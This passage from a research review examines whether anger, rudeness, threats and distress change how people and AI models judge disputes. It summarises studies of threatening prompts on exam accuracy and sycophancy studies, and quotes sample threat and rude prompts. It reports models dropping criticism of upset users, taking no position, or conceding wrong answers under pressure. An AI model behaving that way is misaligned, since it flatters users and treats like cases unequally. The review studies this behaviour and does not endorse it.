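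In a stricter test, Hale and colleagues fitted a similar model to half of the disputes between Americans and used it to predict ratings in the other half. The model explained about 24% of the variance in those ratings, compared with 14% for disputes between two Mexicans and 5% for disputes between two South Africans. Hale and colleagues can't tell whether GPT-4o misread emotions in the Mexican and South African disputes or whether the emotions had different effects.

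None of this shows that anger caused people to feel bad about a dispute. A buyer may get angry because the seller keeps refusing a refund, and later call the process unfair for the same reason. Neither Hale and colleagues nor Rakshit and colleagues report whether the angrier side got better terms.

The difference in impasse rates can be used to estimate how much an angry disputant might have to gain for the anger to be worthwhile. If a calm disputant settles 94% of the time for 50 points and otherwise gets the equivalent of 23 points, the average is about 48 points. If anger lowered the chance of settling to 67%, each settlement would have to be worth about 61 points to give the same average. This is only an illustration, because the impasse rates were measured for pairs, not individual disputants, and frustration may not have caused the difference between the rates.

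### Angry complaints and the people who judge them

Anger could have a different effect on someone who has to decide whether a complaint is true. Hareli, Harush and colleagues (2009) argued in *When scowling may be a good thing* that anger suggests something has blocked the complainant's goals, and therefore that the harm is real. They found that showing anger made complainants more credible and led to better compensation, but only when the complaint was open to doubt. According to *The Psychologist*, the effect reversed when the complaint was clearly justified, perhaps because a scowl then seemed aggressive.

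A simple calculation shows why doubt would matter. Imagine an employee who must decide how much of the $75 to return to the jersey buyer, and who offers an amount proportional to the chance that the complaint is genuine. She thinks that people with genuine complaints are twice as likely to show anger as people who are making them up. By Bayes' rule, seeing anger doubles the odds that a complaint is genuine:

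$$\frac{P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{angry})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{angry})} = 2 \times \frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{false})}$$

If she started at 50%, she moves to 67%, and her offer rises from $37.50 to $50. If a screenshot had already brought her to 95%, she moves only to about 97%, and the offer rises by less than $2. Any dislike of the buyer's manner could easily outweigh that small increase and lower the offer.

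The calculation also depends on anger being more common among people with genuine complaints. If the employee thinks dishonest customers fake anger just as often, a customer's anger gives her no reason to change her mind. If the assumption is right, responding to anger isn't necessarily a bias, because a decider who knows nothing else about the complaint could reasonably treat it as weak evidence.

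Anger can also make a speaker seem less truthful. In two online studies reported in *The influence on perceptions of truthfulness of the emotional expressions* (David, Hareli and Hess, 2015), people with work experience watched videos of an inquiry into a failure at an organisation. They rated speakers who showed anger or shame as less truthful than those who showed no emotion. The effect of anger may depend on the speaker's position. A complainant's anger can suggest that someone harmed them, whereas a person explaining a failure may have something to hide, so their anger could look like an attempt to deflect blame.

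### How strong the anger is

In *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease*, Glikson, Rees and colleagues (2019) tested whether service employees give more compensation to customers who express stronger anger. Across four studies, the effect of anger depended on how far employees accepted inequalities of power as normal or legitimate, an attitude known as power distance.

Employees who accepted such inequalities gave less to a very angry customer than to a mildly angry one, because they found strong anger inappropriate. Employees who did not accept them gave more to the very angry customer, because they felt threatened. The Center for Positive Organizations' *New research suggests very angry customers sometimes get more money* gives Singapore as an example of the first pattern and Israel as an example of the second. Both patterns also appeared among individual employees within the United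 States.

When Glikson and colleagues reduced the sense of threat, employees with low power distance also gave more to the mildly angry customer than to the strongly angry one. They too responded to how appropriate the anger seemed. Strong anger seems to have worked mainly by intimidating whoever decided the compensation. The comparison is between strong and mild anger, so it doesn't show whether a mildly angry customer does better than a calm one.

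*Reciprocal Anger, Threat, or Tracking* (Hunsaker, 2018) describes a theory that strong anger can cross an "impropriety threshold," after which people focus on reprimanding the angry person. The threshold depends on the setting and on that person's status, which would explain why the same outburst could bring a larger refund from one employee and a smaller one from another.

A service employee is not a neutral third party, because she hands out her employer's money, which may make generosity easier, and has to deal with the customer's anger herself. A judge or mediator who is not threatened by the anger may respond more like the employees for whom Glikson and colleagues reduced that threat. If so, a furious complainant would gain less from a neutral third party than from a shop.

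### Anger in front of a human mediator

Friedman and colleagues quote Moore's 1996 book on mediation, which advises mediators to "neutralize" anger and turn the parties' attention to the specific issues in dispute. The eBay results support this advice when the other party is likely to respond angrily. Friedman and colleagues suggest bringing the mediator in earlier to filter the opening comments before the other side reads them. They also think mediators may not always need to control outbursts, because anger did no clear harm when the respondent was vulnerable and expressing it may make people feel better.

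Filtering would protect the respondent from the filer's anger, but the mediator would still read it, so any remaining effect on the settlement would have to come through the mediator. The eBay study can't show whether the filers' anger influenced the mediators' proposals, because Friedman and colleagues did not examine what the mediators did.

Two studies examined how hostility between disputants affects third parties. Ross and colleagues (1997) found that resident assistants, who help settle conflicts in university halls, were less likely to use problem-solving tactics when the disputants were hostile to each other. In an experiment by Thompson and Kim (2000), observers of a dispute were less likely to identify the best solutions when the two parties had a bad relationship.

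Both findings concern hostility between the parties rather than a difference in how angry they are, so they don't show whether a third party would favor the angrier one. They suggest that a heated dispute may lead a third party to overlook a useful trade, such as a refund in return for removing a bad review, which could leave both parties with fewer points.

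## Tests of rude, angry and threatening prompts on questions with known answers

Human third parties seem to solve problems less well when the disputants are hostile. To test whether hostility affects language models similarly, researchers ask a model the same exam questions politely, rudely or with a threat, and count the correct answers. The rudeness in these tests usually targets the model itself, as when the jersey buyer calls the mediator a useless machine.

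Some of this work responds to claims that pressure improves answers. *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), which introduced the EmotionPrompt method, reported gains from adding emotional sentences to prompts. In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin made a stronger claim on the podcast All-In. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Sergey Brin's Interview at All-In Live from Miami*, he said that all models "tend to do better if you threaten them," for instance with physical violence. MediaPost's *Google's Brin Claims AI Works Better When Threatened* quotes "I'm going to kidnap you" as his example. He made the remark offhand after a host said that getting sassy with Google's Gemini worked for him.

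### Threats and tips

A few months later, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested the idea in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you* (2025). They gave five models from Google and OpenAI two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. The first was GPQA Diamond, 198 science questions on which people with a PhD in the field score 65%, and the second was 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, with ten options each. The models answered every question 25 times with a plain prompt and 25 times with each of eight additions. Some additions were threats ("If you get this wrong, I will punch you!"), and others promised a tip of up to a trillion dollars.

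Meincke and colleagues compared eight additions with the plain prompt in five models, which gives 40 comparisons per set of questions. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant differences in each set. They found five on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions, nearly all in the two Gemini models. The additions therefore sometimes had an effect, but seldom the one Brin described. An email warning that the model would be shut down lowered the Gemini models' scores because they sometimes discussed the email instead of answering the question. Adding "This is very important to my career!" lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the science questions by 4 percentage points.

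The largest gain, close to 10 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash in engineering, came from a long prompt that cast the model as an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment and whose predecessor had been killed for not checking their work. The gain did not carry over to the other models, and any of these details could have produced it.

### Average effects and single questions

Scores on individual questions moved much more than the averages. Depending on what was added to the prompt, a model's success rate on a single question could rise by as much as 36 percentage points or fall by 28 in science, and rise by as much as 28 or fall by 35 in engineering. Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt.

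Some of these swings are probably chance. If a model gets a question right half the time whatever the prompt, its scores in two sets of 25 runs will still differ by 28 percentage points or more about 6% of the time, and with 198 questions, this has many opportunities to happen. Rerunning the most affected questions would show which swings are real.

If some are real, they matter for disputes in a way that the average does not capture. Suppose a mediator would suggest a $40 refund to a calm buyer, but anger raises that suggestion by $15 in half of all disputes and lowers it by $15 in the other half. A test of averages would find no effect, because angry buyers as a group gain nothing. Yet every angry buyer would get a different suggestion because of their tone, so the mediator would be treating like cases differently.

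### Two questions out of fifty

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that rudeness helps. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, each in five tones. It scored 80.8% when the prompt was very polite ("Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?") and 84.8% when it was very rude ("You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"). With 50 questions, that gap is

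$$(0.848 - 0.808) \times 50 = 2 \text{ questions.}$$

Dobariya and Kumar ran the test ten times in each tone and found that eight of the ten pairs of tones differed significantly. But the repeats only show that GPT-4o responds to these 50 questions in much the same way each time, so they can't show whether rudeness would help on another 50. If tone changed the answers to only two questions, and was equally likely to help or hurt on each, both changes would favor rudeness one time in four. An AI research tool also wrote the questions and the answer key, and one or two mistakes in the key could create a gap this small.

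The gap nearly disappeared when the same researchers repeated the test in February 2026. In the follow-up, also titled *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) report that GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones. It scored lowest with neutral prompts, at 80.4%.

The follow-up also used 570 questions in 57 subjects from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, and added threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Some effects were large. Under threat, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, answered about 63 fewer questions correctly, a drop of 11 percentage points. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that the model treats hostility as a possible attempt to break its safety rules, which diverts effort from the question, but they call this kind of explanation speculative.

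A third test suggests that models have no fixed reaction to threats. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, again used 570 MMLU questions, made the opening lines similar in length, and told the models to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Follow-up: neutral | Follow-up: threat | Step-by-step test: neutral | Step-by-step test: threat |
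|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 79.3% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 64.2% | 88.3% | 87.0% |

GPT-5-nano no longer lost accuracy, and the effect of a threat reversed in three of the four models. The threats were also worded differently in the two tests, so the reasoning may not be the only cause. Tone still affected the length of the answers, by up to 44% in one model, while accuracy varied by less than 3 points. Part of the difference in length came from the rude prompt's instruction not to give any extra text.

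In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 1,446 questions in six subjects. They compared very rude prompts, which used the same "poor creature" insult, with neutral and very polite ones. Rudeness went with lower accuracy in 27 of 36 comparisons and higher accuracy in five, mostly the opposite of the 2025 result. The differences were small, and only four of the study's 54 comparisons between tones were statistically significant, about one more than expected by chance.

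All four were in philosophy or law. The largest was a 3.2-point loss for Meta's Llama 4 Scout in philosophy, or ten questions out of 311. These results are weak evidence that rudeness does more harm where a question calls for interpretation, as disputes do, because Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect in any subject and most effects faded when Cai and colleagues combined the subjects. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) likewise found that fixed emotional openings usually produced small average changes, which varied with the task, the model and the emotion.

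### Longer and more formal answers

*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Samancioglu, 2025) makes the much bolder claim that threats produced improvements of up to 1,336%. The study gave Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini tasks in ten fields, including policy evaluation and judicial reasoning, with and without added pressure, and collected 3,390 responses.

The scoring explains the size of the figure. Samancioglu measured features such as length, the share of words that suggest analysis or certainty, markers of formal language, and similarity to reference texts in the field. None of these measures whether an answer is correct. The 1,336% figure is an increase in formal language in Claude's policy evaluations. Going from one formal marker per thousand words to about 14 would be an increase of that size, but it would not necessarily improve the policy advice. In another case,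 pressure from an authority figure made the response to a Python sorting task 1,302% longer, but a longer response is not clearly a better one. The pressure that produced the 1,336% increase was also mild, a reminder along the lines of "you are the expert."

Still, these measures can detect changes that don't show up in an exam score. In the condition that produced the 1,336% figure, Claude's responses were 2.7 times as long as without pressure and scored 78% lower on certainty. A mediator that became wordier and less willing to commit might serve the disputants worse, or show the evasive kind of sycophancy, even if it got every fact right. Word counts can't show whether the mediator's judgment also changed.

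### A stricter judge or a better one

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, tested a task closer to judging. Eight models scored how relevant passages were to search queries, from 0 to 3, and Zhang and Li compared these scores with those of human assessors for up to 3,498 query-passage pairs. The scoring rules stayed the same, and only the text around them changed, in five steps from blunt ("Don't waste my time with explanations") to extremely deferential, with three wordings for each step.

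One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed more with the human assessors under both the blunt and the deferential wording. Its agreement rose by about 0.05 from 0.43, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With neutral wording, the model had scored passages 0.54 points higher on average than people did. Both other wordings made it stricter, which brought its scores closer to the human ones. Zhang and Li conclude that tone changed how strict the model was, with no sign that it got better at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

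In an invented example, a model rates the strength of five refund claims from 0 to 10 and accepts those above a cutoff. The cutoff is 3 with a neutral prompt and 6 with a rude one.

| Claim | Strength | Neutral prompt | Rude prompt | Strict human | Lenient human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| B | 7 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| C | 5 | accept | reject | reject | accept |
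| D | 4 | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| E | 2 | reject | reject | reject | reject |

The model's assessment of the claims is the same in both cases because the strengths and their order don't change. Rudeness raises the model's agreement with the strict human from three claims to five and lowers its agreement with the lenient human from five to three.

Zhang and Li put this into a formula. Let $\Delta$ be how much more lenient the model is than the human assessors when the wording is neutral, and $D$ the change in its average score when the tone changes. The change in its distance from the human average is

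$$A = |\Delta + D| - |\Delta|$$

and agreement should rise when $A$ is negative. Suppose rude wording lowers the average score by 0.2. For a model that starts 0.54 too lenient, $A$ is −0.2 and agreement should rise. For one that starts 0.54 too strict, $A$ is +0.2 and agreement should fall. The prediction held fairly well across seven of the models. The correlation between $A$ and the change in agreement was −0.68, even when Zhang and Li calculated the two on different queries.

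They suggest that this could explain why rudeness seems to help in some earlier studies and hurt in others. That account is harder to accept for exam questions, because choosing one of four options is neither strict nor lenient. The blunt wording also discouraged explanations, so the effect may not come from tone alone. Most models barely reacted to rudeness. It changed agreement by 0.001 for GPT-5.5 and 0.011 for Claude Opus 4.8, both much stronger models than those in the politeness studies.

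For a model that decides how much to refund, though, a shift in strictness would be enough to change what people receive. It might also hurt a buyer whose rudeness caused it, since the model would be stricter about his claim too.

### Anger by type, strength and voice

Rudeness to a model differs somewhat from expressed anger, which Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, alongside joy, encouragement and insecurity. They wrote 17 emotional additions to prompts, ranging from mild annoyance to "THIS IS INFURIATING!!!", and had GPT-4o mini generate 415 more. They attached these to factual questions that already included a user's guess, such as that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen.

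Anger lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 92.9% with the generated additions, and by a similar amount with the human ones. Patel and colleagues say this could be sycophancy toward a frustrated user, but the drop is one answer in a thousand and wasn't tested for significance, so it could be chance. Their main results combine mild and extreme anger, so they don't show whether stronger anger has more effect.

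In a second test, they asked which of two pieces of feedback was more positive, one given with the emotional addition and one without. A score of 0.5 means no difference. For anger the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.56, depending on the material and on who wrote the additions, so anger did not consistently make the feedback more positive. Joy scored higher in most cases, up to 0.66. GPT-4o mini generated most of the additions, gave the feedback and compared the results, so the figures may reflect the quirks of one small model.

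People who speak to a model can also sound angry without using angry words. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, turned 353 tasks into speech, each in four versions that combined neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. The frustrated wording kept every number and option and added no insults or threats. The researchers played the clips to eight models that take audio directly as input, and separately asked each model to label the speaker's tone as neutral or frustrated.

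Frustrated wording made the models 41 to 75 percentage points more likely to label the speaker frustrated, while their accuracy changed by between −3.9 and +2.6 points. Luo and colleagues count this as robustness because the models detected the frustration and still answered about as well as before.

The frustrated voice had no detectable effect on accuracy in seven of the eight models either, but for a different reason. When the wording was neutral, the models labeled the frustrated voice as frustrated in at most 3.1% of clips. Human listeners, who heard short excerpts, judged the voice correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the models rarely registered the frustration, the result doesn't show that they can resist it. Seven of the models recognized strong, acted anger in most clips, but those clips contained no tasks, so we don't know whether a disputant who shouted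 at a voice-based mediator would change its answers.

### Assertion, emotion and repetition

In the tests so far, the angry user mostly wanted a correct answer, while someone in a dispute wants a particular answer, whether or not it is correct. Two studies from 2026 had the user push for a wrong answer and varied how the user pushed.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five models that reason about images, using clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without pressure. Then they asked those questions again with a wrong answer attached, either stated alone or backed by the user's belief, conviction, claimed authority or the agreement of others.

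The bare statement led the models to adopt the wrong answer most often, 58% of the time on average, compared with 45% for authority, 40% for social agreement, 30% for belief and 24% for conviction. The exception was Mistral-Small-4, which adopted the wrong answer most often under social agreement and did so 53% of the time under conviction. The bare statement still had the largest effect when Islam and colleagues reworded the messages, but the order of the weaker forms was less stable.

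This may be because a plain statement looks like information about the problem, while saying how convinced the user is marks the claim as an opinion. If that carries over to the jersey dispute, the buyer may do better to write "the listing said Bryant" than to insist that he is certain. However, expressing conviction is different from expressing anger, and a furious buyer can still make a false claim as a plain statement.

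Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, ran four-turn conversations in which the user pushed the same answer three times. The wording of the push was identical in every condition, and only the sentence before it changed. When the user repeated the claim with no added sentence, the models ended up endorsing it in 15.0% of conversations. They endorsed it slightly less often when the added sentence was an emotional opening or a logical fallacy. The emotions tested were joy, despair, a shift from joy to despair and a shift from anxiety to relief. The study therefore shows that some emotional appeals are no more persuasive than repetition alone, but it did not test anger.

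If a model gives way to an angry user in a real conversation, then, the user's repetition or flat assertion may be responsible.

### Judgments without an answer key

What mattered most in the study by Yang and colleagues was the kind of question. Leaving it out of their statistical model reduced a standard measure of fit by 0.485, compared with 0.139 for leaving out the choice of language model and 0.009 for the form of pressure. (Training matters too, and they note that models fine-tuned for warmth endorse more user errors.)

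| Kind of question | Conversations ending with the model endorsing the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Puzzles that one clue settles | 6.4% |
| Puzzles that need many clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

On the hard puzzles, models conceded mostly when they couldn't find the answer themselves. They conceded in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not solve and 3.5% of conversations about those they could. When Yang and colleagues set two of the models to maximum reasoning, those two stopped conceding on hard puzzles.

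More reasoning can't help in the same way when there is no answer to find. Models may stay fairly firm on contested policies because developers train them not to take sides there. No such rule covers personal choices, and endorsing one is often harmless, so the 77% isn't an error rate. A dispute can raise several of these kinds of question at once. What the jersey listing said is a fact, and the accuracy tests give some reason to expect that a capable model will still get it right when the buyer gets angry. There is no answer key for how much of the misunderstanding was the seller's fault or whether a half refund is fair. A model could soften its verdict on those questions for an upset user, as in the juror example, without making a mistake that an accuracy test would detect.

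A test of accuracy also can't show which level of strictness is right when people disagree about it. A mediator could answer every question about the price, the listing and the reviews correctly for both a calm buyer and an angry one, and still suggest a larger refund to the angry one at the seller's expense. Detecting this would require comparing its proposals for calm and angry versions of the same dispute.

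## Tests in which a model judges the conduct of an emotional user

Judgments of someone's conduct have no answer key, so one option for researchers is to compare a model's verdict with a crowd's. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were part of, and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. Myra Cheng and her team tested 11 models, partly on 2,000 prompts based on posts whose writers the forum had faulted (Stanford, 2026). All 11 sided with the user more often than people did. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, opens with a user who had pretended to a girlfriend that they were broke. GPT-4o answered that the user was not at fault and had acted out of a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

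A model might be flattering the user in such cases, or it might just judge users and strangers alike more mildly than Reddit voters do. Li and colleagues, whose study of moods came up earlier, distinguish the two by comparing each model with itself.

### The same post as a stranger's and as the user's own

Li and colleagues ran the comparison from the juror example on seven models, using posts from r/AmItheAsshole. For the independent evaluation, they asked each model to comment on "the narrator's actions," which presented the post as someone else's story.

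GPT-4.1 read every response and recorded whether it blamed the post's author at all, ignoring tone and sympathy. Partial blame and advice to stop or make amends both counted as blame. A response without blame counted as clearing the author, even if it only avoided the question. On a sample of 70 responses, these labels agreed well with the majority view of three human annotators (0.775, where 1 is perfect agreement).

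Of the people the models faulted as strangers, between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) heard no criticism when the models addressed them as users. Rewording a request changes verdicts far less often. Across five wordings of the independent prompt, Claude gave its majority verdict 97% of the time.

The independent evaluation still contained the author's own words, including "I." *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which a model rewrites the post in the third person and calls its author "the main person." This makes it harder for the judging model to mistake the author for the user. But the model doing the rewriting is also told to use neutral language, so the two versions no longer differ only in whose story it is.

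Other work suggests that addressing a model directly affects its judgments. According to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models concede more readily to an argument aimed at them than they expect a third party to. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) found that models adopted the narrator's version of an ambiguous situation in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, but with so few prompts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

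An independent evaluation isn't necessarily correct. In the persuasion study, models acting as observers mostly defaulted to predicting that nobody had changed their mind. The comparison by Li and colleagues does show inconsistency, because the verdicts often differed between two cases with the same conduct.

### What a mood adds

Li and colleagues then added the note about the user's recent mood, which could be angry, sad, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic. In the main version, the note was part of the system prompt, the background instructions given to a chatbot. Chatbots that store memories about their users can give the model such information in a similar way.

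The effect of a mood $e$ is the change in how often critical verdicts disappear:

$$\Delta_e = P(\text{no blame} \mid \text{blamed as a stranger},\, e) - P(\text{no blame} \mid \text{blamed as a stranger},\, \text{no mood})$$

Averaged over the seven models, loneliness had the largest effect, 12.9 percentage points, followed by distress at 10.3. Joy had the smallest, at 7.8, so the effect of anger was between 7.8 and 10.3 points. A model that drops 35 of 100 critical verdicts when given no information about the user's mood would drop about 43 to 45 if told that the user had been angry.

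Every mood, including anger, added at least 17.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Llama and Claude changed least. Emotion had a weaker and less consistent effect on verdicts that started out favorable, so it did more than add random variation.

Claude seemed less steady when the user mentioned the mood directly. In a second version, the conversation began with a message such as "I've been feeling sad lately," and the model's reply stayed in the record. Distress then raised by 16.0 points the share of critical verdicts that Claude dropped. Most other models behaved much as they did with the background note. The second version is probably the better guide to mediation, because disputants will usually tell a mediator directly how they feel.

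It is harder to say how much of this is due to anger in particular. The experiment had no emotionally neutral note, such as one saying that the user had been busy lately. Joy added 7.8 points, and anger added at most 2.5 points more than joy. Any personal detail may make a model gentler. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found that stored user profiles made models more agreeable, and that some models became so even when the added context had nothing to do with the user. Positive emotion may also have its own effect, since Patel and colleagues found more sycophancy with joyful prompts.

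Li and colleagues think models hold back criticism because negative moods signal vulnerability. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects, which fits this explanation. If they are right, a disputant who sounds hurt may gain more from a model than one who sounds furious. The human service employees, by contrast, gave more to very angry customers because they felt threatened.

### How a missing verdict can help

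The scoring of the forum posts can't distinguish a model that judges the user not at fault from one that says nothing about fault. Li and colleagues could make that distinction with a second set of posts, from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion, where people defend views they expect others to reject. Responses to these posts could be scored as agreeing, disagreeing, doing some of each, or taking no position.

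Models softened their disagreement when the opinion was the user's own, even if the user expressed no mood. Llama moved 46.8% of its disagreements to a mixed view, and GPT-5 moved 17.6% of its own to no position. Changes from disagreement to agreement were rare or absent.

Anger mainly led models to take no position. When the system prompt described the user as angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into no position rose by 63.2 percentage points. Distress raised it by 57.9 points. Claude hardly changed under any mood. The GPT-4o figures may come from only a few dozen posts. Models disagreed outright with just 14% of the opinions on average, and both increases match whole numbers out of 38, as does the 13.2% of GPT-4o's disagreements that became mixed views when the prompt mentioned no mood. A change this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

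This is the evasive sycophancy defined earlier, and it can look like a thoughtful reply. When one user complained that a political group was hypocritical, models answered that online discussions can become heated and did not address the charge. Gemini often restated the opinion and called the issue complex. DeepSeek tended to shift to the user's feelings, and GPT-5 sometimes asked open-ended questions. Responses that took no position also scored highest for empathy, as measured by a separate program, so an angry user could feel heard without learning the model's judgment of the opinion.

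Negative moods generally made models less likely to move from a mixed view to full agreement, and GPT-4o also withdrew agreement more often when the user was angry. It seems to have become more cautious in general rather than more sycophantic. This caution helps users whose views it would otherwise have criticized and hurts those whose views it would have supported.

In the jersey dispute, a mediator can gain an angry buyer money just by not correcting him. Suppose the listing clearly described a plain jersey, and the mediator would tell a calm buyer that he had misread it. The calm buyer accepts this and drops his demand for a refund, and both sides take down their reviews. With a furious buyer, the mediator says only that this must be very disappointing and asks what would help. The buyer still believes the seller cheated him, so he holds out for half his money, and the seller pays him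 $37.50 to end the dispute.

A mediator often has good reason not to say who was at fault, since a party who feels judged may leave. The risk is that it will point out the calm party's mistakes but not the angry party's.

### Users who argue back

The simulated conversations in *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) come closer to a person arguing with a mediator than a note about someone's week does. The researchers split 100 posts from r/AmItheAsshole into short pieces of information, which a model playing the poster revealed one message at a time to a second model acting as adviser.

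The simulated user was neutral, apologetic or defensive. The defensive user played someone who believed they had done nothing wrong, and was instructed to blame the other person, challenge the adviser if it sided against them, and get more frustrated if it kept pushing back. After each message, the researchers asked the adviser a multiple-choice question about whether the user was in the wrong and recorded the probability it gave each answer. Neither the question nor the answer became part of the conversation.

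The advisers sympathized more with defensive users. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked whether the advisers' messages sided sympathetically with the user over the other party in the 14 cases where the forum had faulted the author. The table gives the share of messages that did, along with the advisers' final estimate of the probability that the user was at fault. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values set in training.

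| Adviser | Sympathy, neutral user | Sympathy, defensive user | Probability of fault, neutral user | Probability of fault, defensive user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 46% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3B | 11% | 8% | 23% | 29% |
| Qwen 7B | 11% | 22% | 17% | 23% |
| Llama 8B | 26% | 26% | 24% | 29% |
| Qwen 14B | 12% | 27% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen 32B | 13% | 26% | 24% | 24% |
| Llama 70B | 22% | 37% | 36% | 41% |

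On average, the share of messages with sympathy rose from 20% to 28%, while the probability of fault rose only from 27% to 29%. Only Qwen 14B became much more lenient toward defensive users.

Samanta and colleagues report that the user's style had no significant effect on the "balanced" verdict, which gives equal weight to cases where the author was and wasn't at fault. That measure alone would not rule out a bias toward defensive users. If $p_f$ is the average probability of fault when the author was at fault, and $p_n$ the average when the author wasn't, the balanced error is

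$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - p_f) + p_n\big]$$

If defensiveness lowered both probabilities by 10 points, the verdicts would all shift in the user's favor, but the error would stay the same because the two changes would cancel out. The separate figures in the table are therefore better evidence, and they show no consistent shift toward the user. However, they come from only 14 posts and older open-weight models, which anyone can download.

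The defensive users also gave an adviser reason to think worse of them by dismissing the other person's feelings, and this may have offset any leniency that their frustration produced.

These results conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than they first appear to. In the conversations, the advisers almost never gave an explicit verdict, so a defensive user would have read a series of sympathetic messages and never seen the probabilities. A model may reach much the same verdict on an upset user when a question forces it to choose, but still leave that verdict out of its reply.

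### One sentence of distress

If withholding explains much of the effect, emotion should matter less when a model has to give a verdict. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) required nine open-weight models to decide for or against the user and asked for one sentence of explanation. The test used posts whose writers the forum had faulted. In the emotional-pressure condition, the prompt began, "I am really hurt and overwhelmed about this situation."

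That sentence raised the rate of favorable verdicts by 5.2 percentage points, and two rewordings raised it by an average of 6.1 points. These increases are about half the effect of distress in Li and colleagues' study, part of which may have come from responses that did not mention fault. However, the studies used mostly different models and described distress differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

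Asking for a favorable verdict worked much better. When the user wrote "I really need you to tell me that I am not the asshole here," favorable verdicts rose by 15.3 points. Upset people often ask for reassurance, so if a test mixed the two, researchers could attribute the effect to distress when it came mostly from the request.

Distress made no clear difference when Huang and colleagues asked the models to agree or disagree with one-sided statements, such as a claim that someone "does not care about what I have to say." Agreement fell by 0.8 points with the original wording and rose by 1.4 with the rewordings. Again, the models had to take a position.

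Huang and colleagues also measured how easily a verdict changed across eight versions of each prompt, including ones in which the user sounded confident, doubted themselves or asked for an independent judgment. If $m$ of the eight versions produce a favorable verdict, the score for that post is the share of pairs of versions that disagree:

$$\frac{m(8-m)}{28}$$

A post scores 0 if all eight verdicts match, 0.25 if one differs, and at most 0.57, when they split evenly. One model, Qwen3-14B, averaged 0.118, so its verdict must have varied across versions for between about 21% and 47% of the posts, though the events described never changed. Most of the versions contained no emotion, so a verdict that changes when a user gets upset might also change for many other reasons.

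### From one user to two disputants

The emotion in these studies differs from that of an angry disputant. Li and colleagues described a mood unconnected to the quarrel, and Huang and colleagues tested hurt. Only the defensive users in the simulated conversations were frustrated about the dispute itself and willing to become hostile to the AI, and they didn't receive more favorable verdicts. This is only weak evidence against the idea that anger sways a model in the user's favor, because those users were also more dismissive than the neutral ones.

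The models also heard only one side. If the seller isn't there, a model faces no consequence for telling an upset buyer he did nothing wrong. With both parties present, the model might soften its judgment of each, and the effects might largely cancel out. The important measure would then be how much more it softens toward the angry party than toward the calm one. The results of Li and colleagues suggest a difference of roughly 8 to 10 extra dropped verdicts per 100 if the model knows nothing about the other party's mood, and at most 2 or 3 if the other party seems cheerful. Both figures assume that effects measured on single users carry over to pairs, which none of these studies tested.

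The mediator's judgment may depend heavily on how it receives the two accounts. If it reads both in one document, its task resembles the independent evaluation, where it judged people as strangers. If it talks privately with each party, every message comes from a user whom it might avoid upsetting.

A model's instructions could also affect its judgment. Samanta and colleagues found that models acting as advisers judged the user less likely to be at fault in a conversation than when reading the same facts. But the researchers had told the model to judge in the reading version and to reflect back what it heard in the conversation, so part of the difference may come from the role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, likewise found that the effect of personal information on a model's independence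 depended on its role. An AI mediator has to both listen sympathetically and propose terms, so it may soften its criticism while listening and then base its proposal on a view it never shared with the angry party.

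## Simulated bargaining and customer service with angry counterparts

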